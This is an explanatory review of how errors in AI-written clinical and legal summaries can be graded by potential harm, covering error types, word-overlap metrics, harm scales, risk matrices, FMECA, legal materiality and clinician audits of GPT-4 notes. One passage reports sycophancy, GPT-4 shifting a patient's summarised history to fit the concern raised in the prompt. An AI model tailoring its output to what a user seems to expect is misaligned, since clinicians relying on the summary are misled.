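# Weighting errors by harm in clinical and legal document summaries

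## What is a summary error, and what does weighting it by harm mean?

Hospitals, law firms and courts use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize long documents. People who read these summaries, such as a doctor with a patient waiting or a lawyer with several hundred pages of testimony, often have no time to read the original, called the source document. A summary error is a statement in the summary that the source document does not support, or the omission of something the reader needed from it.

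Most tests of clinical and legal summaries count errors or measure how closely the wording matches a human-written summary. Either way, a misspelt clinic name can lower the score as much as a wrong dose. Weighting errors by harm means multiplying each error by a severity weight, a number that reflects how bad the consequences would be if someone acted on the error. Medical researchers have studied this weighting far more than legal researchers have.

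### The documents and who acts on them

A visit note records a single consultation. Software can draft it from an audio recording, and the next clinician to see the patient relies on it. A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for the family doctor who takes over, and the accompanying instructions tell the patient what to take and when to come back. The impression is the short conclusion of a radiology report. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, that it is mainly a message from the radiologist to the physician who ordered the scan. More ambitious tools draw on the whole record. Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, describe a "snapshot" that a model could assemble from recent notes and lab results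 just before an appointment.

In law, a case digest reduces a judgment to its facts, the statutes and precedents it applies, and the reasoning behind the holding. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean set of test questions for language models, covers four stages of court work. In the first, judges use digests to learn about earlier decisions. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) studies deposition summaries that lawyers use early in a lawsuit to assess the case. Managers or their lawyers use a contract summary to see what the company would owe and when, and to decide whether to sign.

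Some of these readers know the source better than others. A doctor checking a draft visit note was in the room an hour ago and may remember what the patient said, but a judge reading the digest of an unfamiliar case has nothing to compare it with.

### Kinds of error

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations, and they sorted the errors into hallucinations and omissions. Some finer distinctions also matter for judging who might get hurt.

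A **hallucination** is a statement that the source does not support. In an example from Goodman and colleagues, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the AI summary added "fever". This is also a fabrication, a hallucination that introduces something entirely absent from the source. Farzi and colleagues show a deposition summary that described a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million. The testimony supported the amount but never specified life insurance.

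An **omission** is relevant content that the summary leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned but the note lacks. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that a missing contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may do as much harm as a fabrication. *TriBench-Ko*, a test in which models accept or reject ready-made summaries, includes a Korean Supreme Court judgment that held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to decide. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary of this judgment that gave the right outcome but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's rebuttal of the lower court.

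A **negation error** turns a statement into its opposite. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, give the example of "No evidence of pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung) becoming "Pneumothorax is present". On the mortgage judgment, another model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the lower court's reasoning, although the Court had rejected that reasoning and sent the case back.

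A **dropped caveat** is a condition, exception, limit or degree of certainty whose omission changes what the remaining statement means. In an example from Li and colleagues, a report describes possible pneumonia as "radiographically indeterminate", but the rewrite states that pneumonia is present. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of model answers based on Canadian case law, includes an answer that changes the source's "shall not" to "may not", which a hurried reader can take for "might not".

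A **misattribution** assigns a true fact, statement or ruling to the wrong person, party, court or source. For example, a summary might list a mother's breast cancer in her daughter's own medical history. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes a legal example in which the source assigned a responsibility to a government commission, but the answer assigned it to the applicant. Crediting a legal standard to the wrong authority can materially alter the analysis, according to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026).

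The labels overlap. Negation errors and misattributions are both hallucinations, since the source supports neither, but they are worth naming separately because nearly every word in them may come from the source. A dropped caveat is an omission that also makes the remaining statement false. Two careful reviewers can classify the same error differently, which is one reason to be wary of comparing totals across studies.

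### Why leaving things out is not in itself an error

Every summary leaves something out. In *Automatic summarising* (1998), Karen Spärck Jones argued that the content of a good summary depends on the situation it serves, its audience and its use, and that its audience may differ from the source's. For example, if a record mentions that doctors once struggled to pass a breathing tube into the patient, a dermatologist's summary can omit this without harm, but an anaesthetist's must include it.

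Every workable definition of omission includes a test of relevance, but researchers use different tests. Asgari and colleagues counted a missing transcript sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2025 study of discharge instructions, requires that the missing information be necessary for safe and effective care. *TriBench-Ko* counts missing facts, precedents and provisions that are "legally constitutive of the applicable standard". The same note could have a dozen omissions under the first test and one under the second.

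Avoiding omissions can also lead to summaries with unnecessary material. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a 2025 study of simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summaries better at keeping important information. But they agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material in only 40.5% of ratings of AI summaries, compared with 91.9% for clinician-written summaries. Superfluous material takes time to read and can make important information harder to find.

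Researchers often don't say who a summary is for. Only 16 of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed specified an audience. One named patients but generated radiology impressions, which radiologists write for other physicians. An omission count from such a study is hard to interpret.

### What word overlap and error counts miss

The usual automatic score is ROUGE, which measures how many words or runs of words a summary shares with a reference text. Bednarczyk and colleagues found it in 24 of the 30 studies they reviewed, and only one of the 30 analysed risks to patient safety. If the reference is "No evidence of pneumothorax", the summary "Evidence of pneumothorax" has three of the four words in the right order and scores about 0.86 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared sequence of words. The summary "Neither lung has collapsed" means much the same as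 the reference but scores 0 because they have no words in common.

Li and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 produce 400 pairs, each with an original and a rewrite. Half the rewrites contained a clinically significant error and half a harmless change, and clinicians checked them. ROUGE-L averaged 87.9 out of 100 on the harmful rewrites and 65.95 on the harmless ones. The design exaggerates that gap, because the team kept the surrounding text in the harmful pairs and trimmed much of it from the harmless ones. But real errors also appear in otherwise correct text, so summaries with harmful errors can also score high in practice. Harmful rewrites that changed a size or distance, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm, averaged 95.8. BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity of meaning, did little better, averaging 97.3 for harmful rewrites and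 93.0 for harmless ones.

The same problem occurs in other fields. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fluency* that a spine report can describe a damaged disc fluently but place it at the wrong vertebra, and that standard text scores routinely fail to penalise the mistake. For legal summaries, Farzi and colleagues fault ROUGE and its older relative BLEU for not measuring factual accuracy or whether a claim can be traced to the transcript.

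Counting errors by hand avoids the problem of wording, but it counts every error equally, whatever the consequences. *TriBench-Ko* notes that a model that invents a statutory provision and one that tells the judge how the case should be decided may get identical accuracy scores, though the risks of using them differ greatly. Totals also depend on how the reviewer separates errors. A garbled line in a medication list is one error, or three if drug, dose and frequency count separately. A yes-or-no check can also miss a change in how severe a finding sounds. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced "marked" lymph node enlargement to "enlarged", and GPT-5, acting as an AI judge, passed the summary as factually faithful.

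### Goodman and colleagues' case for more than accuracy

Goodman and colleagues made an early version of this complaint in the medical journal *JAMA*, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. They wrote that clinical summaries had no comprehensive standards beyond a general recognition that they should be accurate and concise, and objected that many different summaries of one record can all be accurate. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a small demonstration in which Goodman repeatedly gave ChatGPT-4 the same prompts and discharge documents. The summaries differed in the conditions they listed and the parts of the history they stressed. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt raised concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. Researchers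 call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to fit its output to what the user seems to expect. Goodman and colleagues wrote that variations in length, organization and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024).

Doctors recognise diseases partly by illness scripts, which are familiar patterns of symptoms. In the "fever" example, one extra word completed the script for pneumonia. The same word would probably have mattered less in the summary of a wrist fracture. The harm depends on what the reader is about to decide, so the size of an error is a poor guide to it.

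Goodman and colleagues wanted clinical studies of harms and benefits before wide release, and standards that include stress tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. They also asked the US Food and Drug Administration to clarify which open-ended requests turn a summariser into a medical device. Their evidence came from a handful of documents and a model that newer ones have since replaced, so it shows that these problems can occur, but not how often.

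### Expected harm

Expected harm is a way of putting the "fever" point into arithmetic. For a summary with possible errors numbered *i*, it is a sum of products:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \, u_i \, h_i \, s_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that the summary contains the error, *u* the probability that nobody notices it before acting, *h* the probability that harm follows once someone acts on it, and *s* the severity of that harm. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so *u* is the probability of missing an error that the summary contains.

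Asgari and colleagues use a coarser version from medical-device safety, which combines the likelihood of an error with its consequence. Splitting the likelihood into three parts is useful because different people control them. Developers can lower *p*, a reviewer with the source open can lower *u*, and a pharmacist who queries an odd prescription lowers *h*. The incomplete mortgage digest has a high *u* because a reader without the judgment has little sign that anything is missing.

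The numbers in this table are invented. Summary A contains three trivial slips, and summary B contains one error, a 5 mg morphine dose written as 50 mg. Both summaries already exist, so *p* is 1 throughout.

| Error | *p* | *u* | *h* | *s* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clinic name misspelt | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A: past visit dated one day late | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A: same sentence twice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |
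| **A, total** | | | | | **0.12** |
| B: tenfold morphine dose | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 500 | **50** |

B has one error and A has three, so B ranks better by a plain count. But B's expected harm is more than 400 times A's, even on the generous assumption that someone catches the dose error four times out of five.

The comparison can reverse when *p* varies, because a system with a more harmful possible error can still have lower expected harm if that error is rare enough. If one system makes A's three slips in every summary and another makes only the dose error, once in 1,000 summaries, the second system's expected harm is 0.001 × 50, or 0.05 per summary, less than half the first system's 0.12. Their expected harms are equal when the dose error occurs about once in 417 summaries.

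The comparison depends heavily on the weight of 500. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, and its developers chose those multipliers because they kept the ranking of models stable. With 24 in place of 500, summary B scores 2.4, which is twenty times A's score rather than four hundred. A score that uses only severity weights also leaves out *u* and *h*, so it treats an absurd dose that any nurse would query the same as a plausible dose that nobody would query.

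Adding up the products assumes that each error does its harm separately. An invented fever and an invented cough might each mislead no one alone but together suggest pneumonia, in which case the sum would understate the danger. The sum also counts only errors, so a summary that gets every fact right has an expected harm of zero, even if what it puts first influences the doctor's decision.

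## How do medicine and law grade the seriousness of an error?

The comparison between the two summaries in the morphine example depended on a made-up severity of 500. Replacing it with a defensible number requires an agreed way to describe how bad an outcome is. Hospitals have several, because staff had to sort reports of falls, wrong drugs and missed diagnoses long before software drafted notes. Lawyers have a well-developed test for whether an error matters, but little to help them grade how serious it is.

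### Major and minor errors

The simplest clinical scale has two grades. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check every note. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

Doctors can apply this rule quickly, using only the transcript and the note. The condition "if nobody corrected it" sets *u* to 1 in the expected-harm formula, so they don't have to guess whether a colleague would spot the mistake.

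The drawback is that "management" covers nearly everything a doctor does. An invented instruction to repeat a routine blood test changes management, and so does one to stop the blood thinner of a patient with a mechanical heart valve. Both count as major errors, although the extra test means a needle prick and stopping the blood thinner could cause a stroke.

### Scales of harm to the patient

Finer scales grade the injury itself. The World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines five degrees of harm. "None" means no symptoms and no treatment. Mild harm is slight and short-lived, and needs at most something like extra observation or minor treatment. Moderate harm requires a further intervention such as another operation, lengthens a hospital stay, or has permanent or long-term effects. Severe harm requires life-saving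 or major treatment, shortens life expectancy, or causes major permanent damage. The fifth degree is death that the incident probably caused or brought forward.

The WHO drafters thought it desirable to record severity and duration separately, but they followed earlier scales and combined the two. As a result, a patient who needs a second operation and recovers completely can get the same "moderate" rating as a patient whose hand stays slightly numb for life.

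These degrees describe what happened, which makes them awkward for auditing summaries. WHO gives the example of a unit of blood meant for someone else. If a nurse notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it is compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If it is incompatible, the patient may die. The original mistake is the same in all three cases. An auditor of an AI summary usually has no outcome to grade, because nobody has acted on the summary yet, and so has to grade what could happen.

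In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) adapted a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to rate the potential harm of errors in GPT-4's summaries of notes from 100 emergency visits. A senior emergency physician rated each error from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Potential harm |
|---|---|
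| 0 | None |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Need for additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury |
| 4 | Permanent harm, such as lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The highest rating in the study, a 6, went to an error by GPT-4, which wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The removal of identifying details had left a gap in the note at that point, and the model filled it. A summary that left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye got a 4.

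Levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so two physicians who agree about the patient could choose different levels. Only one physician did the rating, so the study can't show how often that would happen.

Williams and colleagues also reported a mean rating of 0.57. A mean treats the steps of the scale as equal, so one error that could kill counts as much as seven that could cause inconvenience. I doubt many doctors would accept that weighting.

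 Their other figure, three errors rated 4 or higher, avoids the problem because it needs only the order of the levels.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared 21 grading schemes. Fourteen included the treatment the patient needed as a result of the incident, 11 the severity of symptoms and 11 their duration. Only six included psychological harm, which WHO's degrees of harm leave out. Among the schemes specific to primary care, four classed a hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate.

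Cooper and colleagues then wrote their own scheme, with worked examples. In one, a doctor prescribed amoxicillin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy. Someone corrected the error, but the patient lost trust in doctors and became extremely anxious about the replacement drug. The team graded this as moderate harm, though on physical outcomes alone it would probably be "none". In an example of severe harm, a copying mistake meant that a pharmacy's label gave the strength of a child's epilepsy medicine as 25 mg per 5 mL instead of the manufacturer's 25 mg per mL. The child received five times the prescribed dose and ended up on a ventilator.

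Different scales can rank the same outcomes in a different order. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a 2026 guideline for researchers, includes examples of two older scales. On the US medication-error index, needing treatment within an hour to stay alive ranks above permanent harm and just below death. The Harvard Medical Practice Study graded survivors by how long they took to recover and how disabled they remained. If an error stops a patient's heart but the patient is completely well three weeks later, the error gets the second-highest grade on the medication-error index and could get the lowest on the Harvard scale.

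### The hazard matrix

A harm scale covers only severity, but the medical-device matrix that Asgari and colleagues adapted also covers likelihood. A reviewer picks one of five levels for each, then reads the risk score from the cell where the two levels meet.

The consequence levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. A single minor injury with quick recovery is rated minor, one patient's death major, and several deaths catastrophic. "Major" is therefore much narrower here than in "major error", which includes anything that could change a patient's management. A mistake in one patient's note would not normally be rated catastrophic unless the same fault recurs across many patients.

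The NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains a matrix with the same level names:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On this grid, an error that could kill one patient but has a low likelihood scores 3, the same as an inconvenience that is almost certain.

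Asgari and colleagues set the likelihood by counting errors in batches of 25 notes. An error was very likely if it appeared in more than 90% of notes, medium if in 10–60%, and very unlikely if in fewer than 1%. These percentages measure how often the model makes the error, which is *p* in the expected-harm formula. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, instead concerns the probability of harm, which also depends on whether anyone notices the error (*u*) and what happens if nobody does (*h*).

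The difference can change which error looks worse. Suppose a model writes a tenfold overdose in three of 25 notes and a wrong but plausible dose in another three. Either error could kill, so with a medium likelihood both score 3 on the NHS grid. But if a pharmacist would stop nearly all the tenfold overdoses, their likelihood of harm is very low and they should score 2.

Small batches also make error rates hard to judge. One error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so an error's rate can count as "very low" only if the error never appears in the batch. But a model that makes an error in one note out of ten will still produce a clean batch of 25 about 7% of the time, so a clean batch is weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors.

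Formal risk analysis is still unusual, as the earlier review of 30 studies suggested. In *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk (2026) found that only one of 32 studies explicitly analyzed the risk to patients, and it used risk matrices.

### Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis

Engineers use Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) to find weak points in a system before anyone gets hurt. They list the ways it could fail, called failure modes, work out the effects of each, and rate how critical it is by its occurrence, severity and detectability. For a summary, a failure mode is a kind of error, such as a missing allergy, and detectability is the chance of noticing it. Asgari and colleagues' matrix leaves out detectability.

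In April 2026, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, by Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues in Geneva, adapted the method to AI summaries. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines drew on the literature and their own brainstorming to produce a final list of 14 failure modes, with a five-point scale for each of the three ratings. Reviewers then tried the list and scales on 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

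The reviewers worked independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved in the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for rating severity and detectability. They gave the framework a mean score of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, and reported high confidence in their evaluations.

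These results suggest that clinicians can learn to use the method consistently. But the test covered only four patients, with an average of nine summaries each, so some of the improvement may have come from growing familiarity with their histories. Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are right. Testing that would require comparing the ratings with what happens to patients when clinicians rely on the summaries.

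### What multiplying the ratings hides

FMECA users commonly multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, a 2025 paper on a closely related method, multiplies ratings from 1 to 10. A high detectability rating means the failure is hard to detect, so a higher product always means a higher priority.

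In an invented example with five-point scales, one failure mode is a missing penicillin allergy, and the other is a wrong date for a routine appointment.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing penicillin allergy | 5 | 2 | 4 | **40** |
| Wrong appointment date | 2 | 5 | 4 | **40** |

The products are equal, but the risks may not be. Suppose one summary in 100 omits the allergy and half give the wrong date. Readers miss each error 80% of the time, and every missed error causes harm. If the wrong date has a severity weight of 5 and the missing allergy 1,000, their expected harms are 2 and 8, so the missing allergy is four times worse. If the allergy's weight is 100 instead, its expected harm falls to 0.8 and the wrong date is worse, although both products are still 40.

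The ratings are only ordinal, so they show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The choice of numbers is therefore partly arbitrary, and it can decide the ranking. A failure mode rated 5, 2 and 2 has a product of 20 and ranks below one rated 3, 3 and 3, which has a product of 27. If the designers had numbered the five levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the products would be 40 and 27, and the order would reverse even though the reviewers' judgments were the same.

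Two-way matrices have the same weakness when people multiply their levels. ELFT's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), from an NHS trust in East London, gives a score of 5 to both a rare catastrophe and an almost certain negligible event. "Rare" means about once in 100 years and "almost certain" about once in four days, so the negligible event happens roughly 9,000 times as often. Equal scores therefore imply that one catastrophe is as bad as about 9,000 negligible events. That ratio may be reasonable, but it is a by-product of the numbering. The trust warns that the scores are "not intended to be a precise mathematical measure of risk".

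Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. If the correct ratings are three 3s and a reviewer can be off by one point on each, the product can range from 8 to 64. PTCOG (2026), a risk assessment report on radiotherapy, cites a study in which experienced assessors' products varied by an order of magnitude. It also describes confusion between occurrence and detectability, because assessors disagree about when an error counts as detected in time. The same question would come up when a doctor corrects a draft note before signing it, which one hospital might count as a detected error and another as no error.

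PTCOG concludes that hospitals can't safely share a fixed threshold for an acceptable risk score when that score is calculated by multiplying ratings such as severity and frequency. In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score with a lookup table that gives priority to severity. Summary auditors could use a similar table and review every potentially fatal error, however rare it seems.

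### Materiality in law

In law, no severity scale for summaries seems to be as widely accepted as the WHO and AHRQ scales are in medicine. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the law professor Daniel Ho says that "we know surprisingly little" about the kinds of mistakes legal AI systems make and how likely they are. Ho points to more than 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases and laws. That number shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't separate the hallucinations that led someone to lose a case from those that only embarrassed a lawyer.

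Lawyers use materiality, the idea that a misstatement or omission matters if it could affect a decision, but the threshold varies. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact missing from a company's message to shareholders is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Court set a stricter test for evidence that prosecutors withhold from a defendant. Such evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

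In a hypothetical deposition, a witness says that the driver was on the phone, then admits forty pages later to not being sure. A summary includes the accusation but omits the doubt. Under the shareholder test, adapted to lawyers, the omission is clearly material, since any lawyer deciding whether to settle would want to know about the doubt. Under the stricter test, whether it is material depends on the rest of the evidence. If phone records show a call at the moment of the crash, the doubt probably changes nothing.

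A reviewer therefore needs to know the case as well as the transcript, much as a doctor needs to know why a patient came in before judging the seriousness of a fabricated fever in a summary. Materiality is also a yes-or-no test, roughly equivalent to the major/minor split. It doesn't distinguish an error in a contract summary that might lead to a late fee from one that might lead to the loss of the client's whole company.

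### Kinds of legal harm

A finer scale would have to cover several kinds of harm, and one sensible way to rank them is by how easily someone can remedy them. The examples in this table are hypothetical, and the remedies are mostly those of US federal courts.

| Harm | Summary error that could cause it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | Wrong date for a judgment | Judges can extend some deadlines, but others are absolute |
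| Lost claim or defence | Missing facts that show the defendant has no ties to the state | Often reversible early on, when parties can amend their filings; some defences disappear if the first response omits them |
| Wrong advice | Missing exception in a contract clause | Fully reversible until the client acts; afterwards, often only compensation |
| Misled court | Overturned ruling reported as upheld | Easy to correct before judgment; afterwards it takes an appeal or a motion to reopen the case |
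| Sanction | Invented precedent that a lawyer repeats in a brief | The lawyer can pay a fine, but damage to reputation may last |

Missing an absolute deadline by a few days can end a case. In 2004 a federal judge gave Keith Bowles, who was in prison for murder, 17 days to file an appeal, although the law allowed only 14. Bowles filed within the 17 days but after the legal deadline. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the appeals court had no power to hear the case, even though the judge had made the mistake. A summary that gave a deadline as three days later than it was could end a client's case in the same way.

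Money can make up for some legal harms, a remedy with no close parallel in the clinical scales. A company that signs a bad contract on its lawyer's advice may be able to recover the loss from the lawyer. Compensation is a poor substitute when a client loses their liberty or their right to stay in the country. Jose Padilla, a lawful US resident for 40 years, pleaded guilty to drug charges after his lawyer wrongly told him not to worry about deportation. The Supreme Court held in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) that the advice fell below the constitutional standard. The ruling gave Padilla a chance to undo the plea, but only after years of litigation.

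Sanctions such as fines harm the lawyer, but an error can also harm the client, who may lose a claim. In medicine, WHO records consequences for the hospital, such as media attention and legal trouble, separately from harm to the patient. Without a similar separation, a legal scale could rank a fake citation that embarrasses the lawyer above a less visible omission that loses the client's case.

### The older model from translation

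Translators have graded errors in text for much longer than AI researchers have. Their most widely known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s. A reviewer marks each error and assigns it a type, such as a mistranslation or a wrong term, and a severity. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't stop the reader from using the text. A major error seriously affects understanding or use, and a critical error makes the text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm.

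The usual severity weights are 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. Reviewers add up the penalty points and adjust for length, for example with this formula:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{penalty points}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

A 500-word text with four minor errors and one critical error has 29 penalty points and scores 94.2. Without the critical error it would score 99.2.

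The weights are no more scientific than the numbers in a risk matrix, but anyone can see that one critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones, and can argue for a different ratio. Such a trade-off is much harder to find when the score is a product of three ratings.

Dividing by length, however, gives longer texts higher scores for the same errors. In a 2,000-word text, the same five errors give a score of almost 98.6, although the critical error is just as dangerous. Some organisations therefore fail any text that contains a critical error, whatever its score.

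Translation error weights are harder to apply to omissions in summaries. A translator should normally keep everything, so a missing sentence is an error and the reviewer only has to decide how serious it is. In a summary, the reviewer must first decide whether the missing sentence was relevant before giving the omission a weight of 1, 5 or 25. In law, materiality could serve as the test of relevance.

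## What have clinicians found when checking AI summaries?

### GPT-4's notes from mock consultations

The largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written notes is still the one by Asgari and colleagues. They ran 18 experiments with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, each testing a different prompt or workflow on 25 transcripts, nearly all from mock primary care consultations. Fifty doctors compared the 12,999 sentences in the resulting 450 notes with the transcripts to find hallucinations, and the 49,590 transcript sentences with the notes to find omissions.

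| | Total | Major | Share that were major | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% | 0.64 |

The paper gives a rate of 1.47% for hallucinations, as a share of the sentences in the notes, and 3.45% for omissions, as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Counting errors per note makes them comparable. A hallucination was over two and a half times as likely to be major as an omission, but 100 average notes contained about 64 major omissions and only 19 major hallucinations. If readers miss both kinds equally often, omissions account for most of the expected harm unless a major hallucination is, on average, more than 3.4 times as harmful as a major omission. The major/minor rule can't be used to check this, because it treats all major errors alike.

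Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 reversed a fact from the consultation, 33 mixed in an unrelated topic and 20 gave a cause that the transcript didn't support. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and the patient should do next. The reported shares were 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms section. These appear to be percentages of all 191 hallucinations, since they add up to only 37%. If so, nearly half of the major ones were in the plan. Only 10% of major omissions concerned the explanation and plan, while 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% their history, medication or social background.

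Error rates differed widely between experiments. In one, GPT-4 had to break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. The 25 notes from that experiment contained 25 major hallucinations, 30% of the total across all 450 notes. Another experiment produced 61 of the 286 major omissions. The per-note averages therefore combine results from good and bad prompts, a mixture no hospital would use. The total of 450 also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison.

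All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing an AI note-writing product, and the company's senior clinicians made the final decision on each error. The company had an interest in which errors counted as major, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Summaries of hospital records

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarize the doctor's full note from each of 100 emergency department visits. Two trainee emergency physicians checked every summary. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-3.5's. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% left out something clinically relevant, 42% contained a hallucination, and 10% contained an inaccuracy, meaning they misstated a detail from the note.

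Only three errors scored 4 or more out of 7: the false stroke diagnosis, the missing eye pressure, and the hospital's emergency stroke alert being left out of a summary. Three errors are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under one to almost nine per 100 summaries.

Omissions were more harmful on average than hallucinations (0.67 versus 0.42 on the harm scale), unlike in the Tortus audit. The content of GPT-4's hallucinations may explain this. Seven of the 48 were warnings about when to return to hospital, which a doctor might well have given without writing them down. Another 15, including the false stroke diagnosis, filled gaps where identifying details had been removed from the researchers' database. A hospital summarizing its own records wouldn't have those gaps, so it might see fewer hallucinations.

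*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024), from the same university, provides the most useful comparison with human writing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Physicians had already written their own version for each stay. Two hospital physicians per stay, from a group of 14, checked both versions against the full set of notes without knowing which was which, and scored harm on the same 0–7 scale.

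| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mean harm per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Overall harm per narrative | 0.84 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo's errors were on average no more dangerous than the physicians', but it made more errors, mostly omissions, and reviewers rated its narratives as more than twice as harmful overall. Reporting only the average severity of an error would have hidden this difference.

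Both overall scores were still below 1, the level for inconvenience or passing distress. GPT-4 Turbo made six of the worst errors, those scoring 4 or more, and the physicians made five. Ten of those eleven were omissions. The difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may not have been errors, since a doctor who has looked after a patient can know things that aren't in the notes.

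A more recent audit had a very different result. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026), both physical therapists, personally checked 11 summaries from a general hospital in Kyoto. The hospital used a commercial service from Ubie, which did not disclose the underlying model. Nakano and Imura adapted Asgari and colleagues' rule and called an error major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, for example in planning rehabilitation or handing over care.

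The clinicians found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one major omission in 11 summaries. Only two summaries had no errors. Major hallucinations were more common than major omissions (0.91 versus 0.09 per summary), the reverse of the Tortus audit. Twelve of the hallucinations were "contextual", which usually meant presenting an old assessment as the patient's current condition. Six were fabrications, including illnesses the patient didn't have, and five of those were major.

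None of the 19 hallucinations was a negation error, compared with 29% in the Tortus audit. At that rate, 19 hallucinations would include no negation errors only about once in 700 tries, if errors are independent. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but 11 summaries aren't enough to establish the cause. The source documents may have mattered, since patients in a consultation answer "no" to many questions, while a therapist's record consists largely of measurements that change over time.

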